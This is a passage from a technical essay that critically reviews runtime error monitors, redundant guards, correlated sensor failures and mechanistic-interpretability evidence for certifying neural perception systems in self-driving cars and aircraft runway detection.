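instead of on its prediction P alone, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the result towards the correct answer, but it also incurs a penalty, so it pays off only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. The result isn't a probability. Engineers have to find a safe threshold for c by testing, and they have to do it again whenever the model changes.

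Developers can also run several detectors side by side and flag objects on which they disagree. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures of how reliable such a group is for individual objects but does not yet validate them on public datasets.

A fourth kind of monitor measures how far the network's activations lie from those it produced on the training data. If μ is the average activation vector in training and Σ describes how the activations vary around it, a common measure of distance is

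d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The monitor weighs each deviation by how unusual it is. If one neuron typically varies by 1 in training and another by 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds ten times as much distance in the second neuron as in the first (assuming the two vary independently). The monitor uses the network's internal values, but nobody needs to know what they represent.

SMIRK's second network, which also compares images with the training data, caused most of the system's missed pedestrians. It only checks boxes that the detector has drawn, so it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

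Researchers evaluate this sort of monitor on out-of-distribution benchmarks, which contain things absent from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five, which include animals, unusual vehicles, and small obstacles such as boxes and debris. It trains its method on German street scenes with random objects from another collection pasted in. One of its two metrics is the false positive rate, the share of normal pixels that the monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This rate has to be very low for the monitor to be useful, because even a rate of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image.

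*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) refines such tests by grading unfamiliar objects as near, far or farther, according to how much they differ from familiar ones. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that no dedicated benchmark exists for lidar.

A good score on these benchmarks shows that a monitor can detect objects outside the network's trained classes, such as a cow on the road. It is weak evidence that the monitor will notice when the network misses a pedestrian in a pale coat, because pedestrians are a trained class. If the network represents the pedestrian as more asphalt, its activations will resemble those for the many empty roads in its training data, and their distance from the training activations will be small. Out-of-model-scope monitoring tries to address this by looking for inputs on which the network errs, whether or not they are unusual.

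### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts errors from the driving conditions and shows the basis for its predictions. They ran the pretrained detector YOLOv5x6 on the 10,000 evaluation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and recorded where it missed objects. After discarding images with incomplete labels, they used 6,127 to train the monitor and 2,626 to test it.

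The monitor describes each image by eight attributes, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. It groups similar conditions into clusters, each with a typical example p. An image with conditions o belongs to a cluster to the degree

1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ² measures the cluster's spread. Because membership is a matter of degree, the rules that link clusters to errors are called fuzzy. Training produced ten clusters, and the rules marked two as unreliable, one of them a dark city street on a clear night. Salvi and colleagues turned the other eight into a readable operational design domain.

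They also built a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle from behind. It assumes one stopped vehicle every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images a second, so 0.22% of images would show one. The estimated miss rate in the eight clusters is 23% per image, which gives a hazardous miss in 0.051% of images, or about one every 2.2 km.

That would be a terrible result, but it counts every missed image as a crash. The same safety case assumes that a collision takes 14 misses in a row. If successive misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion, but they probably cluster, as with the stop signs. The safety case doesn't show where the true risk falls between these extremes.

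Salvi and colleagues then compared their monitor with others on test images from the permitted conditions. This table gives the share of misses each monitor caught, calculated from their published scores.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
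| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

No monitor did clearly better than chance, since each caught roughly the share of hazardous misses that flagging the same number of images at random would catch. The test had only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the fuzzy monitor's 0% catch rate isn't strong evidence against it. Misses of all kinds were far more common, and on these the fuzzy monitor did slightly better than chance, flagging 4.2% of images with a missed object compared with about 3.2% of all images.

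Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without making the detector much less available. They are right about availability, but their figures don't support the claim about safety. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the bad conditions, which left little for a monitor to improve. But the detector still missed an object in about 41% of the remaining images. Weather, light and contrast apply to a whole image, while much of what makes a detector miss a particular person or car is probably specific to that object.

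### Do the guard and the network fail together?

The main objection to guarding is that a guard can catch a missed pedestrian only if it can detect people itself, which a simple sensor such as a photocell can't do. If the guard uses a neural network, an assessor has the same doubts about it as about the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), where they hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of the picture of the world that a learned perception system builds. A learned guard builds such a picture too.

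Two imperfect detectors could still be enough if they rarely failed together. Let each miss a fraction p of encounters, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both miss the same person is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

For the detector and guard that each miss one person in 100, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss |
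|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 |

A correlation of 0.01 already doubles the risk. With 0.6, the guard is almost useless, because the detector alone would miss 1 in 100.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. The correlation was about 0.7 when both networks learned from the same images. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while different architectures made almost no difference. The networks' errors coincided almost completely on the images where they were most confident, but the correlation fell to about 0.25 on the images where they were least confident. Monitors that rely on uncertainty or disagreement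 are therefore weakest against confident errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

Proving independence also takes a lot of data. Showing that the correlation is no more than 0.01 would take about 38,000 encounters by the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use, even if the true correlation is zero. That is slightly more than the 37,000 encounters that the guard was supposed to make unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that developers can't validate an assumption of independent failures.

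The usual reply is to use different sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if a car could operate safely with cameras alone or with radar and lidar alone, each system failing at rate p, combining the two would give a failure rate of p². This is plausible for the pale coat, since a lidar doesn't depend on the contrast between cloth and asphalt in a camera image. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell further, but not far enough to give the promised savings in testing. They warn that this result doesn't carry over directly to real cameras, lidars and radars.

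Real sensors share some weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they fail. Rain, snow and fog scatter light, which degrades both cameras and lidar. Radar is much less affected by weather but can report ghost objects when its signals bounce off several surfaces. The correlation between camera and lidar failures therefore varies with the weather, and a low correlation measured on sunny days would be misleading in fog.

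*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much two detectors disagree about each object and relates that disagreement to the object's attributes, which could reveal such patterns. But in ordinary driving, where nobody has labelled the scene, there is no disagreement to measure if both detectors miss a person.

Another reply is that the guard can check a simpler property. The lidar certificate only has to show that the lane is clear, not recognise a pedestrian, so the monitor needs no learned component. I find this the most convincing reply because it removes the network from the check altogether. The drawback is that the monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock and has to stop for both. A clear lane also doesn't always mean the car should proceed, since the space beside a stopped school bus may be empty until a child steps into it.

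Guards can also check physical consistency. Chow and colleagues consider a failure in which a car steers towards a concrete barrier because sunlight on the barrier looks like a lane line. Their certificate adds lidar points along the supposed line, and the monitor checks that these lie on the road surface. They imitated the failure by raising one of two tape lines on a platform, and the monitor rejected the certificate. However, the monitor could not check how the controller located the road surface, so they had to trust that step. SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in mid-air is a simpler check of the same kind. Such rules catch physically impossible outputs, but they miss a road that wrongly appears empty, because an empty road is possible.

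### What would remain for internal evidence

When a car with lidar has a solid obstacle in its lane, a guard could make internal evidence almost unnecessary. An assessor who accepts the proof, the sensor and the brakes doesn't need to know whether the detector relies on dark cloth.

Many tasks have no such check. A lidar certificate can't establish what a traffic light shows or whether a school bus has extended its stop arm. A car with only cameras can't use one, and software that reads an X-ray usually has only that image. In these cases the guard is likely to be another learned model, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some trust in AI is unavoidable. They name explanations among the ways to reduce how much trust is needed, along with diversity and very narrow operating conditions.

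Internal evidence could be particularly useful for testing whether a learned guard is independent of the network it guards. Suppose engineers find a feature for dark cloth in both the detector and its guard, and switching it off makes pedestrians disappear from both outputs. The engineers would then know that the two share a weakness without waiting for both to miss the same person. In a safety case, this would be a defeater for the claim of independence. Finding no shared feature would be much weaker evidence of independence, because two networks can miss the same person for different reasons.

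The network's features could also be better warning signs than weather and brightness, and some researchers already try to predict failures from sparse features. A monitor that uses these features only has to predict when the detector will fail, which engineers can test directly without a complete explanation of why it fails.

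## The case for internal evidence: a runway-detection network

Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take about three billion hours without one, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation gets within a factor of 100 of its target largely because engineers specify every component and work out how it can fail, but they can't do that for a trained network.

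Romeo Valentin and three colleagues at Stanford University tried to fill part of this gap for a network that helps an aircraft land. Their May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, is the most direct attempt yet to use mechanistic interpretability as evidence for certification. It proposes a test of what the network has learned and an in-flight monitor.

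### A test that a sound network should pass

Valentin and colleagues argue that a good test score can't show whether a network has learned what runways look like or relies on a shortcut. A full explanation of the network would settle the question, but they accept that nobody can give one for a modern network. They instead propose checking conditions that any trustworthy network would have to meet.

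The paper chooses two properties that a landing system's network should have. First, the network should represent the structure of the scene, such as runway edges, markings and the horizon, separately from incidental appearance, such as haze, lighting and colour. Second, its output should depend mostly on the structure. The paper calls the parts of the representation that carry structure "contentful" and the parts that carry appearance "stylistic".

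A necessary condition is most useful when a network fails it. If a network's output depended mostly on haze, an assessor could reject it without knowing anything else about it. A pass is worth less, and Bayes' rule gives its value:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | shortcut)

Suppose an assessor thinks a network is equally likely to be sound or to rely on shortcuts, and sound networks pass 95% of the time. If networks that rely on shortcuts pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the network is sound from 50% to about 90%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 51%. The value of the approach therefore depends on how often networks that rely on shortcuts fail.

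### How the network finds a runway's corners

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system with three stages. First, a detector draws a box around the runway, and software crops the image to that box. A second network then finds key points such as the runway's four corners. Finally, ordinary geometry uses those points and the runway's recorded dimensions to calculate the aircraft's position.

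Valentin and colleagues built a network for the second stage. The network has to be very precise because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

The images come from LARD 2.0, which renders the same landing approaches in several programs. Valentin and colleagues used four of these: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite pictures from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. About 64% of the images show airports with parallel runways, so they painted a small coloured square in a corner of the image to show which runway the network should find. They had no runway detector for the first stage and imitated one by choosing random crops until a crop contained the whole runway.

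The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information between them. It splits a crop of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and produces a vector of 384 numbers for each. Most of the network is DINOv2-S, a general-purpose vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

The last step, which engineers call the head, turns these vectors into four positions. For each corner k it has a list of 384 weights, w_k. It multiplies these weights with the vector z_p of each patch p to get a score, and then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

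α_pk = exp(w_k · z_p) / Σ_q exp(w_k · z_q)

The estimated position of the corner is the average of the patch centres c_p, weighted by these shares:

position_k = Σ_p α_pk c_p

Suppose an image has three patches in a row, centred at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of its width. If their scores for one corner are 0, 0 and 3, the shares are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the estimated corner lies at 0.76. The averaging lets the network place a corner between patch centres, which it needs to do because the centres are 14 pixels apart.

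Valentin and colleagues deliberately kept the head small, with only 1,536 weights. It can't compute much, so the earlier layers must do nearly all the work of finding the runway, and the patch vectors must contain the result. An analyst who finds a feature in those vectors only has to trace it through one multiplication and a weighted average, whereas in most perception systems they would have to trace it through dozens of later layers.

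They trained one version of the network starting from DINOv2-S and another from random weights, with twice as many passes through the data for the second. Each number below is an average over five training runs.

| Starting point | Median error, training images | Median error, test images | Mean error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 1.3 pixels | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| Random weights | 1.5 pixels | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

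Valentin and colleagues consider a median error of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable for computing the aircraft's position. Still, close to half of the test images have an error of two pixels or more. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of images have far larger errors, which they attribute to something hiding the runway or part of the runway lying outside the frame.

The two networks fit their training images almost equally well, but the one that started from random weights does much worse on new airports. We might expect a good internal test to detect that difference.

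### Sorting 512 atoms

Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD to see what the patch vectors contain. K-SVD is a dictionary-learning method that predates the sparse autoencoder and solves the same problem. Valentin and colleagues call each feature direction in the dictionary an atom. K-SVD sets a hard limit on the number of active atoms, here eight of 512 per patch, instead of penalising the use of many.

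The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it holds the dictionary fixed, finds the atom that best matches a vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used eight atoms. Then it adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, 2025) found that a faster version of this method was competitive with sparse autoencoders on a standard set of tests for language models, with similar results for DINOv2. It is mildly reassuring that two very different algorithms seem to do about equally well.

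The next step uses the four image sources. An atom that responds to threshold markings, the white stripes at the start of a runway, should be active about equally often in all four, because all four show the same runways. An atom that responds to the way X-Plane draws grass should be active mostly in X-Plane images. For each atom j, Valentin and colleagues measured the share of patches on which it was active in each source, and calculated the coefficient of variation:

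CV_j = standard deviation of the four shares / mean of the four shares

Here are two invented atoms:

| Atom | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold markings | 4.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.07 |
| Simulated grass | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.16 |

They labelled the half of the atoms with the lower CV "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". The labels don't depend on whether an atom helps to locate corners, which is a strength because it lets them test afterwards whether the network uses the contentful atoms.

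They also looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of the atoms. Four contentful atoms responded to features such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while four stylistic atoms responded to rendering artefacts and ground textures.

The reliance score is meant to measure how much the head uses each atom:

score_j = ‖W d_j‖ × (share of patches on which j is active) × (average strength when active)

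W contains the head's weights for all four corners and d_j is the atom's direction, so ‖W d_j‖ measures how strongly the atom affects the patch scores. If both invented atoms have ‖W d_j‖ = 1.5 and an average strength of 2, threshold markings score 1.5 × 0.04 × 2 = 0.12 and simulated grass scores 0.06. The contentful share of the total is then 0.12 / 0.18, or 67%.

For the real networks, the contentful share was 82% with DINOv2-S and 80% for those trained from random weights, and it varied by about five percentage points between training runs.

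### What this could reveal that a test would miss

Networks for finding runways pick up the style of their training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector on X-Plane images alone, and it did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. They could find this out just by testing it on other images, without looking inside the network.

A network trained on all four sources could have the same weakness. It might learn a different cue for each source, such as one for X-Plane's runways and another for the colours of Bing Maps, and then pass tests on all four, even at airports absent from its training data. The weakness would go unnoticed until the network was given images in a fifth style, such as those from a real camera on an aircraft. But the network's atoms would be specific to particular sources, and those atoms would account for most of the reliance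 score. This would give an assessor a reason to reject the network even though it had passed every available test.

This is the best argument for the method, and I think it's a good one, but it applies to a fairly narrow class of failures. Anyone who can sort atoms this way already has images from several sources, and can also train on some sources and test on the rest.

### Would a network with shortcuts fail?

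Valentin and colleagues test whether a network separates content from style in a way that no network can fail. They split the atoms at the median, so half of them are contentful by definition, even in a network that has learned only textures. The only evidence that the labels mean anything is the pictures, which show eight of the 512 atoms, taken from what the paper describes as a slightly curated set.

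A network could fail the other condition, that its output relies mostly on contentful atoms. Both networks that Valentin and colleagues trained passed, with shares of 82% and 80%, although one has a median error two-thirds larger than the other. They point out that the two shares are statistically indistinguishable and so can't explain the gap in performance. A necessary condition doesn't have to rank networks that both meet it. The weaker network may use the right structure and locate it less precisely. But the method still has no example of a network that failed this condition, which they could have made by training the same network on X-Plane images alone.

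The 50% of atoms that are contentful is also the wrong baseline for the 82% figure, because the reliance score and the CV both depend on the average rate at which an atom is active. That rate is a factor in the score and the denominator of the CV, so an atom that is active more often gets a higher score and, if the spread between sources stays the same, a lower CV.

A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the atoms are active at the same rate in all four sources, and each of the others is active at that rate in only one source. Let every atom have the same strength and the same effect on the head, so that the head has no preference at all for content. Averaged over all images, a stylistic atom is active a quarter as often as a contentful one. The contentful share of reliance is then

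1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80%

Real atoms won't divide so neatly. If each stylistic atom were active in two sources, the same calculation would give 67%. A rare atom may also look stylistic only because it responds to something found at a few airports, since Bougacha and colleagues had to discard different images from each source. The right comparison would be the contentful share for a head with random weights. If that were also near 80%, the result would reflect which atoms are common rather than what the head has learned. Valentin and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would take very little computing.

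The reliance score also mishandles the head's final averaging. If a corner atom produced the 3 in the earlier example of three patches with scores of 0, 0 and 3, adding a haze atom that raises every score by 3 would give 3, 3 and 6. The shares depend only on differences between patches, so they would stay the same, and the estimated corner would stay at 0.76. Yet haze would get three times the corner atom's reliance score, because the haze atom is active on three patches and the corner atom on one. Removing the haze atom would not change the estimate, while removing the corner atom would move it to 0.5. This error can go in either direction, since an atom that is active everywhere could represent haze in one source or clear sky in all of them.

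Ablation would avoid these problems, and it should be unusually easy here. The atoms feed directly into the head, so an engineer can subtract one atom's contribution from the patch vectors and recalculate the corners without rerunning the rest of the network. This would measure the atom's effect in pixels, which is what matters for landing. If a stylistic atom moved just a tenth of the weight from one patch to its neighbour, the corner would shift by 1.4 pixels, most of the way to the two pixels at which position errors become serious. A stylistic share of 18% could therefore be harmless or dangerous. Valentin and colleagues leave ablation to future work.

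The reliance score also leaves out whatever the eight atoms fail to capture. The atoms account for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors, but the head also uses the rest. The 90% figure comes from a sample of one summary vector per image and the four patches the head weighted most, while the reliance score averages over all the patches, most of which show background. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) analysed DINOv2 with a dictionary of 32,000 atoms and found that the model's representations are partly dense rather than strictly sparse. If that also holds for the runway network, a limit of eight atoms per patch may leave out something important.

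The dictionary fitting and all of these measurements used test images. I don't think this distorted the results much, since the fitting used no corner positions and about 237,000 vectors for 512 atoms. But it means nobody has checked whether the same atoms are contentful at other airports.

### Four sources that share a clear sky

The method treats whatever all four sources have in common as content. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this danger, using clear skies as an example. If the network used some effect of bright, clear weather to find the runway, the atom responsible would be active in all four sources and count as contentful.

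This is a practical worry because Bougacha and colleagues restricted LARD 2.0 to good weather so that they could compare sources, some of which can't render rain or night. The sources also use the same aircraft positions and the same large commercial airports, and every runway has painted threshold markings. None of the images comes from a camera on an aircraft, so any quirk common to rendered images would also be mistaken for content.

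Some of the four sources are also more alike than others. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and Bougacha and colleagues found that detectors trained on one did reasonably well on the other. Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite pictures. An atom that responds to the grain of satellite photographs could be equally active in these three sources and inactive in X-Plane. Its CV would be 0.58, compared with 1.73 for an atom found in only one source, and whether it counted as contentful would depend on where the median fell.

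The opposite mistake is also possible. An atom that responds to runway edges only when X-Plane draws them would count as stylistic, even though it concerns the runway. A feature's presence across several sources suggests that it matters for the task, but someone still has to check what it responds to.

### A monitor for missing runway features

The head returns four positions even for a picture of a forest, because its shares always add up to one. Valentin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks whether the network has detected anything runway-like before the aircraft uses the positions.

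The monitor averages the patch vectors with the head's own weights, so that it examines the parts of the image that influenced the answer. It expresses this average as a sum of at most eight atoms, and notes only which atoms are active (a_j = 1) and which are not (a_j = 0). It then calculates the probability that the image is within the network's scope:

P = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

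The constant b can't be positive and the weights β_j can't be negative. The monitor therefore treats an image as untrusted by default, and each active atom can only raise the monitor's confidence. A penalty on the weights during training sets most of them to zero.

For instance, suppose b is −4 and the atoms for markings, edges and tarmac have weights of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. With all three active, the sum is 2 and P is 0.88. With only markings active, the sum is −1.5 and P is 0.18. An engineer can see at once which atoms were inactive, whereas a monitor based on distance from the training data shows only that the input is unusual.

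At the setting that Valentin and colleagues highlight, the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were contentful. They tested it on crops that contained the runway and on crops from the same images that excluded all four runway corners. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that in a random pair with one crop of each kind, the crop containing the runway gets the higher score 96% of the time.

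Most of the 34 atoms would probably have been contentful anyway, because the overall look of an image can't distinguish two crops of it, and an atom that works in all four sources is useful on more images than one that works in a single source. The 78% is therefore weaker evidence than its distance from 50% suggests.

The test is also easy. A crop without any corners would reach the network only if the first stage had selected the wrong part of the image. The monitor would be useful when that happens, but it is more worrying when the crop contains the runway and the network puts a corner ten pixels off. Valentin and colleagues had the error for every test image, so they could have checked whether the monitor's confidence was lower when the error was large, but they don't report doing so.

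Valentin and colleagues call the condition they want to detect "out of model scope", an older term that originally referred to errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) defined a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and argued for judging monitors by whether they reject wrong answers. In one of their examples, brightening photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A perfect detector of brightened photographs would reject all of them, including the 80% that the classifier got right, and would accept the ordinary photographs that the classifier got wrong. Across 27 sets of unusual images, Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor's success at detecting unusual images could give a false impression of safety, even when it was very good. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard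 to choose a monitor's threshold.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied that standard to runway detection. They trained a small detector on the first version of the LARD images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Under their strict definition of a correct box, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. They compared three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain, and the second checked whether the image's brightness, colour and texture were normal. The third, an internal monitor, recorded the range of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections and flagged any image whose values fell outside that range.

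| Monitor | Images with errors it rejected | Correct images it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% of all images | 15.9% of all images |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The internal monitor caught only about one error in five, though this was roughly twice what rejecting the same number of images at random would achieve. It caught almost as many errors as the other two monitors with less than half the needless rejections, which is a point in favour of using internal information. But it did badly on damaged images. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of images and the internal monitor rejected only 6% of those failures. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

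Dario and colleagues' monitor runs on a different network and uses internal values without interpreting them, so the 34-atom monitor might do better. Still, the comparison suggests that a monitor could have an AUROC of 0.96 for noticing a missing runway and catch far too few errors to be useful. Dario and colleagues also kept each runway's images together when they divided their training data, because pictures of the same runway are so similar. Valentin and colleagues used 70% of their crops to fit the monitor and 30% to test it, and don't mention separating the crops by runway.

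### What a certifier could do with it

EASA wants explanations that help engineers and certification staff detect residual bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour. The runway study would give a certifier a starting point for this, which an average pixel error does not. The certifier could look at the patches behind each atom and ask why the network relies on one that responds to grass, or why no atom seems to respond to runway edges. The monitor's 34 atoms are few enough to review one by one.

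The certifier would not learn how many pixels of error the stylistic atoms can cause, or how the network behaves in rain or with a real camera. The study also covers only the second of the landing system's three stages, and only one type of network. I would treat the 82% figure as a description of this network and give it almost no weight as evidence of safety, because nobody has shown that a bad network would score lower.

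Valentin and colleagues list several steps towards evidence ready for certification. Besides ablation, they want to check how completely the dictionary covers what the network represents, and whether retraining the network produces the same atoms. They also propose a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful for a given task. This specification would change the most, because engineers could write down in advance that a landing network must represent runway edges and threshold markings in all weather and from every image source, and an assessor could then check whether it does. This would restore a little of the link between requirement and implementation that aviation relies on for ordinary software.

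A more immediate check needs no new data. LARD 2.0 contains about 26,000 images from a fifth source, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, which the study left out. Valentin and colleagues could train several networks on different mixtures of the other four sources, score each network's reliance on stylistic atoms, and measure its errors on the Flight Simulator images. If the networks that relied most on stylistic atoms made the largest errors, the score would have predicted a failure that tests on the original sources could not show.

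## Does looking inside find hazards that testing missed?

An experiment like this would show whether internal analysis can expose a weakness that the available tests miss. Supporters of internal evidence think it can, while people who rely on road miles or guards doubt that it adds much to careful testing. The two sides are often discussing different things, because "finding a hazard" can mean three different tasks.

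An engineer who already suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on dark cloth could look inside the network to confirm it. The engineer could also test the detector on photographs of people in pale coats, which is usually cheap. If nobody has thought about clothing, the analysis has to find the problem without a prior suspicion to guide it. Finding it would directly shrink Area 3 of ISO 21448, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Once the car is on the road, a monitor could use the network's activations to predict that the detector is about to fail. The alternatives are monitors that check the weather, the image or the network's confidence.

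Discovering hazards that testing missed is the hardest of these to demonstrate. A convincing case needs a previously unreported flaw, an internal analysis that led engineers to it, and a later test that made the system behave dangerously.

### A rear camera and a car ahead

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) analysed two end-to-end driving models, iPad and GTRS. Both models score many candidate paths for the next few seconds and pick the one with the highest score. GTRS gives each path separate scores for progress, collisions, obeying traffic lights and several other qualities. Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on the layer just before the scoring, where one vector per path summarises the scene.

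The iPad model receives images from a backward-facing camera. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed those images, the feature activations stayed the same. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera, which means small changes in its images would not change the prediction. They suggest that the model could do well on its training data without using the rear view, and that other models trained on the same recorded drives may share the weakness. A car driven by such a model could change lanes in front of a faster vehicle.

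A benchmark score would not have revealed this, because it doesn't record which inputs the model used. But a tester could also have found it without an autoencoder, by blacking out the rear camera, rerunning the same scenes and checking whether the planned paths changed.

The finding about GTRS depends more on internal analysis. Several of its features respond to a car directly ahead, and one of them influences the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard measured this by setting the feature to its average value and recording how much each score changed. They attribute the influence to cars often queuing at junctions, which makes a car close ahead a clue in the training data that a traffic light is nearby.

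Nobody has shown that this reliance causes failures, though it could, such as at a red light with no queue or behind a driver who runs the light. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so either the reliance is harmless or the benchmark contains hardly any scenes in which it would matter. Comparing red lights with and without a car ahead would help settle this, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't report such a comparison. For now, the feature is a potential functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448 and a good reason to run that comparison.

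### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to repair GTRS. They found a feature with a negative influence on several scores and set it to zero, along with two other features closely correlated with it. They then scored the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives.

| Score (higher is better) | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
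| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original model, without an autoencoder, scores 0.524 overall. The edited model scores 0.069 higher, a large gain for a change that needed no retraining.

Part of that gain may be luck. Motzkus and Bernhard scored the edited model on the NAVSIM evaluation set and don't describe a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. If they chose the features on the scenes they later scored, the improvement would probably be smaller on new scenes. They picked features by their influence, without trying every combination, which makes a lucky result less likely. They don't report the effect of removing three features at random.

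The comparison with the original model has another weakness. Inserting an autoencoder changes the model's behaviour even if nobody removes anything, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Inserting one of the larger autoencoders that Motzkus and Bernhard tried was alone enough to raise the score to 0.552, two-fifths of the way from the original score to the edited one.

The edited model also drives more cautiously, since its progress fell by 0.10. An engineer could make GTRS more cautious without editing any features, by giving predicted progress less weight in the choice of path. If that produced the same improvement, we would have learned little from the three features about what was wrong with the model. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the features by their influence and correlation, but don't identify what in the scene activates them. An assessor would therefore learn that the model improved,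 but not which hazard the edit had removed.

### Edited traffic lights and stop signs

Manav Gagvani and eight colleagues at Purdue University built their own planner for *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route (left, right or straight on). The route can be read from the planner's features with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive because the researchers had supplied the route as an input.

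The average accuracy of 98.3% should also be compared with a simple baseline. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures can average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of the scenes involve driving straight, so a program that always answered "straight" would be right in that same share of scenes.

Gagvani and colleagues then measured how much the features depend on the camera. They ran 9,000 images with every combination of three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 19%. The remaining 67% depended only on the route and the car's own motion. Earlier researchers had shown that planners can do well on recorded drives by relying on the car's past motion, which would be a serious shortcut. The 67% doesn't prove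 that this planner takes that shortcut, because the experiment deliberately varied the route and the motion a great deal, but a safety engineer could use it to decide where to look.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera images. A vision-language model proposed one realistic change per scene, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. They kept the route and the motion fixed, so any change in the features came from the edit.

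A separate experiment increased one feature at a time and measured how much harder the car braked. If a feature that responds to a red light also makes the car stop, its response to the edit and its effect on braking should have the same sign. They did in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explains about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. An analyst who saw a feature grow when a pedestrian appeared and concluded that it makes the car brake would be wrong about four times in ten. A few features were much more dependable, including one that increased braking in all 64 of the scenes where it was most active.

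In the study's most worrying example, the editor added a clear stop sign to an image, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. Gagvani and colleagues present this as a limitation of their editing method, but a safety engineer who saw only the image and the path would want to know why the sign had so little effect.

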